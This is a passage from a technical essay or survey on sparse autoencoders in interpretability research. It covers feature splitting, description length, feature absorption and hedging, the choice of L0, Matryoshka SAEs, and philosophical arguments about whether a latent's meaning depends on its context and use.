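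Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, since the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". But L0 is 2 for the smaller dictionary and 1 for the larger one. The penalty used in training is also lower for the larger dictionary. If "blue" and "square" are arrows of length one at right angles, the six-latent dictionary activates each at strength 1, and its penalty is $2\lambda$. The nine-latent dictionary has an arrow of length one along the diagonal between them and activates it at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides put together, so the combined latent always has the lower penalty, even if colour and shape are completely independent.

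A small dictionary prevents this because it has no room for the combinations. With ten attributes of three values each, 30 latents are enough to describe every attribute separately, but it takes 59,049 to cover every combination. As researchers enlarge the dictionary, they give training more room to replace reusable parts with frequent combinations. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point with a latent for "red triangle", which lowers L0 without improving the reconstruction. (A related problem, absorption, leaves a general latent silent where a specific one has taken over.)

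The example weakens the splitting argument as a claim about networks. The number of latents goes from six to nine, and each is narrower, but the network has not changed and we have learned nothing new about it. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary for a reason unrelated to explanation. If researchers chose dictionaries by a better criterion, the splitting might stop.

### Choosing the shortest description

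*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes such a criterion, based on description length. This is the total number of bits needed to send someone the dictionary and then, for each of the network's activations, a message listing the active latents and their strengths. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best dictionary is the one with the smallest total among those that reconstruct the activations within a chosen tolerance.

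A dictionary with one latent per data point is now a bad choice. Each message only has to identify a single latent, but the dictionary contains the whole data set, so sending it saves nothing. At the other extreme, a very small dictionary may take few bits to send but require long messages.

Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate the length of a message as at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to say which latent is active, and $B$ is the number of bits for its strength. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but their formula actually gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest messages, although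 the comparison flatters it because its reconstruction is imperfect, as they acknowledge.

They also tested the criterion on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and very wide ones contained latents that looked like whole digits from the data set. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these in width, and its latents were pen strokes that several digits share. This is a counterexample to the idea that no dictionary size stands out. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) has since used description length to compare 288 configurations for a vision model.

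If all nine combinations of colour and shape in the earlier example are equally likely, naming one of them takes $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3$, which is also about 3.17 bits. The messages are equally long, so the total lengths differ only by the size of the dictionary. If each direction has 512 numbers at 8 bits each, the three extra directions in the dictionary with nine latents take 12,288 bits, so the description that uses six latents is shorter by that amount.

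This result depends on a code designed for inputs with exactly one colour and one shape. Other codes give different message lengths for the same two dictionaries:

| How the message describes the latents | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| One choice of colour and one of shape, or one choice of combination | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| On or off for each latent separately | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
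| A list of active latents, with 7 bits for each strength | 19.17 bits | 10.17 bits |

In the last row, the nine-latent dictionary saves 9 bits per message, so it makes up for its extra 12,288 bits after about 1,366 inputs. The middle row is a problem for the proposal. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits for each latent separately because they argue that people need to understand each latent without keeping track of the others. But counting "red", "green" and "blue" separately makes no use of the fact that an input has only one colour. The compound latents then score better, even though colour and shape are the more natural description. Codes that group related latents can avoid this, and the researchers suggest building such structure into SAEs.

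The best choice of units also depends on how often features occur together in the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-off features, A and B, which a dictionary can represent with two latents or with three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". L0 is always lower with three. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, two latents require 0.938 bits per input and three require 0.954, so giving the combination its own latent makes the description longer. If they coincide on 8% of inputs, two latents still require 0.938 bits but three require only 0.685. The same network could therefore need a separate latent for the combination when the data is legal documents but not when it is recipes.

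Description length therefore gives a best grain only for a particular combination of data set, tolerance, numerical precision and coding scheme, not for the network as a whole. This still counts against the splitting argument, because once an analyst has fixed these things, the best dictionary can be calculated. That dictionary can also include several levels of detail, such as both "dog" and "greyhound", if the code is hierarchical. In a hierarchical code, the message mentions "bird" only if "animal" is already active. The message is never longer than it would be with separate latents for birds and for other animals, even though more latents are active.

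The shortest description may not be the easiest to understand. Bricken and colleagues had tried minimising total information a year earlier and found that lower totals did not generally correspond to latents that seemed more interpretable. Runs with hundreds of active latents could have lower total information than much sparser ones if their reconstruction error was low.

### When a split explains more

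Being able to split a unit doesn't show that the split explains anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a finer dictionary may reflect structure in the model, or may only score better on the SAE's training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports the second possibility by deriving splitting from the conditions an optimal sparse dictionary must meet.

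Sometimes a split makes an explanation worse. The survey describes a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something. One attribute of position in this task has only two values, yet an SAE spread it over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. Anyone who studied those latents one by one would probably miss the attribute. Splitting can also hide a unit's causal role. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) considers a direction that influences attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. If two latents share that direction, each accounts for only part of the effect, and a test for single latents with large effects may miss both.

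In other cases the narrower latents are worth having. As Bricken and colleagues point out, a network that represented "the" and "physics" separately would have to add their effects on the next word. If a network predicts words after "the" in physics more sharply than this sum allows, it must represent the combination itself, and a dictionary without a latent for that combination is incomplete. By the same test, a latent for blue squares is redundant if later layers respond to a blue square exactly as the separate effects of "blue" and "square" would predict.

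People can disagree about whether a particular split is useful. In the smallest dictionary for the one-layer model, a latent fired on every word-initial token "P". This puzzled Bricken and colleagues because the model could handle a single token without using the layer. They think the many narrower "P" latents in larger dictionaries explain it. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the same latents as an example of wasteful splitting. To settle the disagreement, we would have to merge the narrow latents and measure how much worse our predictions of the model become.

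The argument shows that training larger SAEs is not enough to reach canonical units. Leask and colleagues conclude the same, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The best size for picking out a concept with one latent varied across eight classification datasets. But they studied two fairly small models, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. If a network does have natural units, an SAE with the usual penalty could still divide or combine them as its dictionary grows, as it does with three colours and three shapes.

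## How sparsity produces impure units

The sparsity penalty favours a latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". It can also mix two features when one implies the other, even if the dictionary has enough latents to represent them separately. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this second effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

### A latent with a hole in it

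Suppose a model has one feature for tokens that start with S, present on 10% of tokens, and another for the word "short", present on 1%. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the two directions are at right angles. Because "short" also starts with S, its activation is the sum of the two directions.

If the SAE has one pure latent for each feature, "short" activates two latents and every other S word activates one. The average number of active latents per token is

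$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.11$$

Now suppose the "short" latent's dictionary direction becomes "short" plus "starts with S". The encoder of the S latent subtracts the "short" direction, so its score is still 1 on "sand" but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", where it stays off. Every reconstruction is as perfect as before, but "short" needs only one latent:

$$0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.10$$

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favors it. Partial absorption also helps. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction, the summed activation is $0.01(2-\delta) + 0.09$, which falls steadily until $\delta$ reaches 1. This calculation allows dictionary vectors of any length. If their length is fixed at one, the "short" latent must fire at 1.41 when $\delta = 1$, and the sum is about 0.104, still below the 0.11 without absorption. A TopK SAE has no penalty term,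 but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent, which can then reduce the error.

The S latent fires only on S words, so its precision is 100%, but it now misses some of them, so its recall has dropped to 90%. Recall drops further whenever another S word gets its own latent. By the two-criterion definition, the "short" latent is less monosemantic than the S latent because it carries two variables, even though it looks cleaner because it fires on a single word.

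Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside a broader one, the broader feature's latent switched off whenever the narrower feature was present. When the narrower feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the effect was only partial, and the broader feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

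### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers needed a feature whose correct value they knew for every token, so they chose the first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters and asked it for the first letter of another word. They also trained linear probes, classifiers that use one weighted sum of the activations, to recognise each letter. They compared these probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

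Latent 6510 looked like a detector for S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the model was using the S information inside the "short" latent.

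To measure how often this happens, they collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent for that letter was off. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

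The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in sparser ones. Sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while denser ones had the reverse, and no SAE matched the probes. The researchers concluded that changing size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

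The measured rates are probably too low. The test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

### Mixtures in a dictionary that is too small

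Large dictionaries increase absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that smaller ones cause another kind of mixing.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for both "starts with S" and "short". A pure S latent reconstructs the other S words perfectly, but on the word "short" it misses the whole "short" direction. This gives a squared error of 1 on that word and an average of 0.0100 over all tokens. Tilting the latent's direction to about 0.11 parts "short" to one part S raises the error on other S words from 0 to 0.012 but lowers the error on "short" to 0.78. The average falls to 0.0089, so the best single latent is a mixture of the two features.

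This is feature hedging. It comes from the reconstruction loss, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove it here, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as the pure one. Hedging requires only that the two features be correlated, not that one imply the other. A latent for one feature picks up a negative amount of the other if the two are negatively correlated, and stays pure if they are independent.

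To detect hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent's direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the further training should remove that part. They measured this change and subtracted what random directions would produce. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, every SAE showed some hedging, but it was much more severe at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, the new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links.

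A researcher who makes the dictionary smaller to reduce absorption therefore gets more hedging.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with room for every feature will mix them if too few latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, it combined correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features and held to the same limit of 5 had a higher error, 4.88.

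This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error at each level. A researcher who applied that standard would reject the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but in the toy model it left many latents correct, whereas a low L0 affected all of them. An SAE that began training with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered the L0 to 11, but one that began with too low an L0 kept many incorrect latents.

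The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the overlap between dictionary directions, which become more similar when many latents contain the same features. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also performed best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents each. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

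However, there may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, they saw signs that the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments, letter latents in the earlier layers were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50, and the best value varied by letter.

Raising L0 can also make rare latents less stable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether latents stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the probability of staying active fell from 0.645 when 32 latents could be active at once to 0.497 when 128 could, even though reconstruction improved. These latents often rank just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them out of the active set. Some of them may track the wording itself, in which case they should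 switch off, but that doesn't explain why they became less stable as L0 rose.

### Composed latents and near-duplicates

Absorption requires one feature to imply the other, whereas a composed latent, such as one for "red triangle", combines features that can each occur without the other. Composed latents that share a feature have overlapping directions in the dictionary. If the directions for red, triangle and square are at right angles, the latents for "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain red.

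*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures composition by the similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour. This similarity was considerably higher in six standard kinds of SAE than in the paper's own design, discussed below. Absorption also makes directions overlap, since the "short" latent that carries the S direction resembles the S latent, so the measure isn't specific to composition.

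A latent can also combine a feature with its context. Zhang and Wang call one form of this feature sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same dictionary direction but fire in different places. An SAE might have separate latents for colour in different grammatical roles. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The latents fired on 316 and 57 tokens of the test text, with 7 in common, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same test word more likely by a similar amount.

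Their finding that latents with the largest shares of activation are harder to interpret comes from more than 600 SAEs of seven designs. They divided each SAE's latents into quarters by this share, which they call dominance. To score how interpretable a latent was, they gave a language model an explanation of the latent and three texts on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active. The language model had to order the texts by how active the latent was on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

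The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap was small and not significant for two of the seven designs, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. Dominant latents also did worse in synthetic data, where the researchers knew the features and could test the latents without a language model. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

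Sparser SAEs also tended to concentrate their activation in fewer latents. In GPT-2 small, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Zhang and Wang leave open whether a stronger sparsity constraint separates features or mainly suppresses weak latents while the dominant ones stay mixed. The correlation doesn't settle this, but it means that a low L0 is poor evidence of monosemanticity.

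### Why inspecting latents one at a time misses this

An explanation based on a latent's strongest examples would look right despite absorption, because the examples don't show it. The S latent's examples would all contain words that start with S, and a reader wouldn't notice that "short" was missing. The "short" latent's examples would all contain "short", and nothing in them would suggest that the latent also carries the information that the word starts with S.

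*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of absorption to "incoherent splitting", in which two latents divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. For example, each might fire on a different set of mathematical terms, with no discernible reason for the division. Each latent looks monosemantic by itself, and "mathematics" fairly describes both. A score for single latents can't detect the problem because it lies in the relation between them.

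DECODE is a visual tool for diagnosing such failures, tested on an SAE with 16,384 latents. Before anyone judges the explanations, it shows pairs of similar latents side by side, and a person decides whether the boundary between them makes sense. A classifier learns from these decisions and extends them to other pairs. The latents form about 134 million pairs, so people can review only a selection. But choosing pairs by similarity of direction could miss some cases of absorption. Latent 1085, for example, had only a small component along the S direction, but that component mattered because the latent fired so strongly.

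### Nested dictionaries

The main proposed repair is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. In their largest experiment, the first 2,048 latents formed the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on up to 65,536. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, so training minimises the sum

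$$\sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. Without a hole, the smallest dictionary reconstructs the S part of "short" and has a squared error of 1. With a hole, it reconstructs neither part, and its error is 2. The larger dictionary can still activate one fewer latent by absorbing the S direction, but doing so now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

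On Gemma-2-2B, this worked well. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that applies the TopK limit on average across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. The drawbacks were modest. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

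But nesting makes hedging worse, because the inner dictionaries are small. If an inner dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, the loss favours tilting the S latent towards "short", as it did in the single-latent SAE. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose giving the nested dictionaries different weights in the loss. Hedging adds some of the narrower feature to the broad latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two cancel. In a toy model with one broad feature and three narrower ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. But different features need different weights, and *Feature Hedging* reports that hedging and absorption both remain.

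Matryoshka SAEs have other weaknesses. In Zhang and Wang's study, the most dominant quarter of their latents scored 61.6% and the least dominant quarter scored 66.5%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across training runs or sparsity levels. Researchers also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the design can keep broad and narrow latents together without showing which levels of detail the network itself uses.

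### A defect of the method or a conflict of aims

Bussmann and colleagues regard absorption as a defect of the method. They describe the problems of large SAEs as "artifacts of myopic training objectives" that simple changes can overcome. They reduced absorption by about 90% at the same L0, which partly supports their view. A dictionary can therefore be sparse without much absorption.

On the other reading, sparsity and conceptual purity are different aims that sometimes coincide. The derivation of absorption supports this. The dictionary with absorption is the better solution to the problem researchers set, so a more effective training algorithm would find it more reliably. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption by also requiring broad latents to be useful without the narrow ones, but it keeps the preference for fewer active latents.

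The two readings are compatible. Absorption is a defect that researchers can reduce, but they do so by adding an assumption about how features are organised that sparsity doesn't provide. Nesting suits features that form a hierarchy, but it doesn't similarly protect correlated features with no hierarchy between them, and its small inner dictionaries may mix them.

The experiment on latent 1085 is evidence against the view that absorption is only a mismatch with human categories, and that "S words except 'short'" is as good a unit as "S words". A single direction carried the S information for "short" as well as for other S words, and the model used it to answer. At least in this case, the network had a shared variable, and the SAE split it between latents because this made the description sparser.

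## The argument that meaning depends on context and use

Even if researchers agreed on whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the right level of detail, a unit might not have a single meaning. Researchers usually label a latent from the examples that activate it most strongly. This assumes that the latent means the same thing wherever it fires, and that its meaning can be stated without describing the rest of the network. Lewis Smith rejects both assumptions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He adapts the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about words to argue that a unit's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

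### Two cases

Smith met the first case while studying how small language models handle relative clauses. In "The cat that the dogs chased is asleep", the verb has to agree with "cat", so the model must track whether that noun is singular or plural. Smith found latents that seemed to carry this information. But when he looked at the examples across a whole dataset that activated them most strongly, many of the latents appeared to stand for something more specific. Within the circuit for relative clauses, such a latent still works as a marker of noun number, so he doesn't conclude that the more specific meaning is the true one. He gives no counts, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

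His second case is hypothetical. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter of the repetitions so far. The counter has an exact role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A transformer that repeats an operation across its layers might need a similar variable, and an analyst who looked for a common theme in the texts that activate it would find none. A latent for "third item in a list" is different, because the list is in the text. Smith concedes that networks may not contain such counters. But ruling them out would require claiming that a transformer can only do shallow computations in one pass through its layers, which he considers a very strong claim.

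The counter is a problem for labels based on input, but not for the definition of monosemanticity based on a single causal variable, since the number of repetitions is one variable. The noun-number latents are a bigger problem, because the same latent seems to mean different things in different places.

### What activates a latent and what the latent does

An SAE's training doesn't require a latent's encoder weights and dictionary direction to match in meaning, so the weights can detect one concept while the direction promotes another.

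*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what activates a latent with how the latent affects the next token, using latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. An AI agent described what activates each latent, and a language model then wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not. The description passed if at least 80% of each kind behaved as predicted. The agent also intervened on the latent and described the next tokens that became more likely. This second description passed if the tokens it covered accounted for at least half of the total increase, after subtracting the decreases for any that became less likely.

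Of 250 latents, 215 passed both tests. For 29.3% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same concept, as with a latent that responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. One such latent responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". For the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

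The middle group is weaker evidence for Smith than its size suggests. Language models predict the next word, and after a mention of tourism the next word is more likely to be a destination than "tourism" again. A latent that detects tourism and promotes destinations can therefore serve a single function. The classification also depends on how finely concepts are divided. Trucks and "freight" count as different concepts, but construction materials and "mortar" count as the same one. The unconnected 7% are better candidates for units with two meanings, though some may have a connection that nobody has noticed.

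In practice, a label based on input can be a poor guide to what a latent does. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe a latent that fires strongly on "primary". Amplifying it enough makes the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school", rather than write about primary things. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) that descriptions based on activating texts better predicted when a unit fires, while descriptions based on its effects better predicted those effects. The differences were often as large as 15% to 30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved both predictions.

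Researchers can also examine the two halves without running any text through the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares a latent's encoder with the model's token embeddings to find the tokens it recognises, and its dictionary direction with the model's output weights to find the tokens it promotes. A latent passes if its top tokens resemble each other and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed on the output side, but over half did in the last layer. On the input side, the pass rate was high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, but varying the cut-offs changed the trends little. An early latent can thus have a clear input meaning without a direct output meaning, and late latents can show the reverse.

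Some latents influence which earlier tokens an attention head takes information from, a role that neither list of tokens would reveal. Each latent had this role in only a few heads. To check that the effect was real, the researchers removed latents they had identified from the weights as directing a head's attention, and compared the effect with that of removing control latents of the same size that fired at the same position. In the typical pair, removing the identified latent changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much. This is a concrete version of Smith's claim about use, since the same latent can matter greatly to one head and hardly at all to another.

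### Latents for a single word

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what should be the easiest case, latents that respond to one word and its variants. They picked latents whose dictionary direction closely matched the embedding of one token. They removed each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 text sequences and measured the change in the model's score for that token as the next token. For comparison, they removed other latents with similar activation from the same SAE. They did this in all 208 layers covered by seven combinations of model and SAE.

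Removing the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of the 208 layers, but the individual effects were often small. For latents that stand for ordinary nouns, the score fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6% if the other scores stay the same. Only 13% of these latents changed the score by more than 0.1. For latents that stand for numbers, the average fall was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%, and 58% changed the score by more than 0.1. The effects for nouns may be small partly because a latent that detects a noun has uses other than predicting the same noun again.

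The latents' effects also depended on their depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a latent from the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from the first quarter. Removing an early latent disrupted later layers much more, partly because more layers come after it. Two latents for the same word at different depths can therefore have the same label but very different roles.

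The choice of SAE matters too. Cho and colleagues matched latents for 627 tokens across two kinds of SAE for the same Gemma models, and latents from one kind had larger effects on later layers. They also report that SAEs from the LlamaScope collection were far more redundant, with the token keeping roughly its previous rank after 96% to 98% of removals. But they tested those SAEs on Llama-based models and the others mostly on Gemma, so the models may account for some of the difference. The matched comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that a latent's role depends partly on the SAE it comes from. This complicates the idea that a latent's meaning is its use in the network.

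### The regress objection

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. His main reason is a regress, which he now thinks was always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Suppose a model understands a concept by activating a unit for it. We can then ask how the unit understands the concept. If it does so through another unit, the same question applies to that unit. If it simply understands, we have explained the model's understanding by putting a smaller mind inside it, which philosophers call the homunculus fallacy.

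Smith's essay shows why this matters with the example of a network that recognises Arabic. Saying that it does so "with an Arabic unit" only begins to explain how. The unit might just detect Arabic letters in a token, or it might respond to Arabic grammar. Both could have the same label, but the second would be much harder to explain mechanically. We have to examine what feeds into the unit to find out which it is.

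The regress is a good objection to treating a label as an explanation, but it doesn't show that a unit cannot have a single meaning. Earlier layers compute a unit's value by multiplying and adding numbers, later layers use that value, and the unit's meaning can consist in this role. None of this requires understanding, so the regress stops there. Smith himself says that functions give representations their meaning. That view is compatible with defining a unit's meaning by its causal role, but not with the idea that a unit means "Arabic" independently of the rest of the network.

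### Knowledge that no unit represents

A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that systems also have tacit representations, meaning that they can behave as if they knew or wanted something that no part of them stands for. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses Dennett's example of a chess program designer who criticises a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helps predict the program's play, but the program contains no statement to that effect.

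Cummins distinguishes several ways information can be present without being explicitly represented. It can lie in the order of operations. If a program for diagnosing faults checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, the power supply must be working by the time the program reaches the capacitors, even if nothing in memory records this. Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" lead to a house without mentioning its address, and a chess program with weak tactics for the centre might bring out its queen early because good opponents keep forcing it to. Finally, a program can execute a rule without representing it. An instruction to move the queen early would produce that behaviour, but the program could not reason from the rule or check it against evidence.

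Smith applies the distinction to neural networks. A network that plays chess could look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or it could have a collection of circuits and heuristics that produce the right moves without any unit for the rule. His other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it selects a move because a long search gave better results, there must be a variable for the choice, but there may be none for the reason. Smith suggests that circuits may come first and that features are sometimes just their by-products.

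This argument is about completeness. If no unit stands for the knight rule, there is no unit to call monosemantic or polysemantic. Even if every latent in a dictionary were monosemantic, the dictionary would still leave out the rule. The rule might occupy an identifiable part of the weights, which is one reason to take the weights apart as well. Nobody knows how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this sense. AlphaZero shows that tacit computation is possible, but its search is a separate procedure, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

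### Holism and separate features

If the meaning of a unit depends on its use, that meaning may depend on the whole network. According to holism, a similar view in the philosophy of language, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs suggest an alternative, that "king" may get its meaning from parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader" rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince".

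Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that the discovery of interpretable latents doesn't refute holism. Being able to rebuild an activation from latents does not make those latents parts of its meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and we can recombine them to make different words, but we learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

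Because latents are interpretable, Grindrod also looks at what they respond to. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* noticeably activates four latents. One responds to forms of "grow", one to "-ing" endings, one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. The first provides nearly all of the word's core meaning, and the others mostly reflect its grammar and context. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B includes latents for salt, air conditioning and a programming keyword, which don't look like basic ingredients of other meanings either. Grindrod therefore treats latents as additional items, alongside words, in the same network of similarities.

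This proposal works only if the items can be counted. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction had a meaning, there would be infinitely many items. Grindrod appeals to the intuition that we shouldn't expect a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible for this pair, but lukewarm does lie between cold and hot. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as the threshold for "tall". Testing how the network responds to intermediate directions would give better evidence than intuition.

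Holism doesn't refute monosemanticity either. A chess knight has one role, even though what it can do depends on the board, the rules and the other pieces. A unit could likewise have one meaning that depends on its relations to the rest of the network. If so, researchers couldn't establish that meaning by studying the unit alone, and a unit with the same label in another network might mean something slightly different.

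### One variable with many uses

The most direct reply to Smith is that a variable can have many uses without having many meanings. Suppose a unit is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. One later component uses it to choose between "are" and "is", and another uses it to choose between "they" and "it". If we change the value from 1 to 0 and both choices become singular, a single variable explains both uses. The unit has no effect on a verb such as "walked", which is the same in the singular and the plural, but that doesn't give it a second meaning. The same reply applies to the loop counter, the tourism latent, and latents that influence only a few attention heads, provided each carries the same information wherever it is used.

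A single variable can't describe a unit whose value stands for different things in different contexts. For example, a computer can use the same memory location for a loop counter in one routine and a price in another. A unit can also carry two variables at once. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 for plural nouns in ordinary text and 8 for those in legal text. A component that responds to any activation above 0 uses the latent as a marker of plurals, while one that responds only above 5 uses it as a marker of legal plurals.

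Smith's noun-number latents might be like this, since their strongest examples look narrower than their role in the circuit. The examples alone don't settle the question, but we could test a latent by raising its activation from 2 to 8 in ordinary text. If this only made plural verbs more likely, number would be enough to explain the latent. If it also made legal words more likely, the latent would carry something about the type of text as well.

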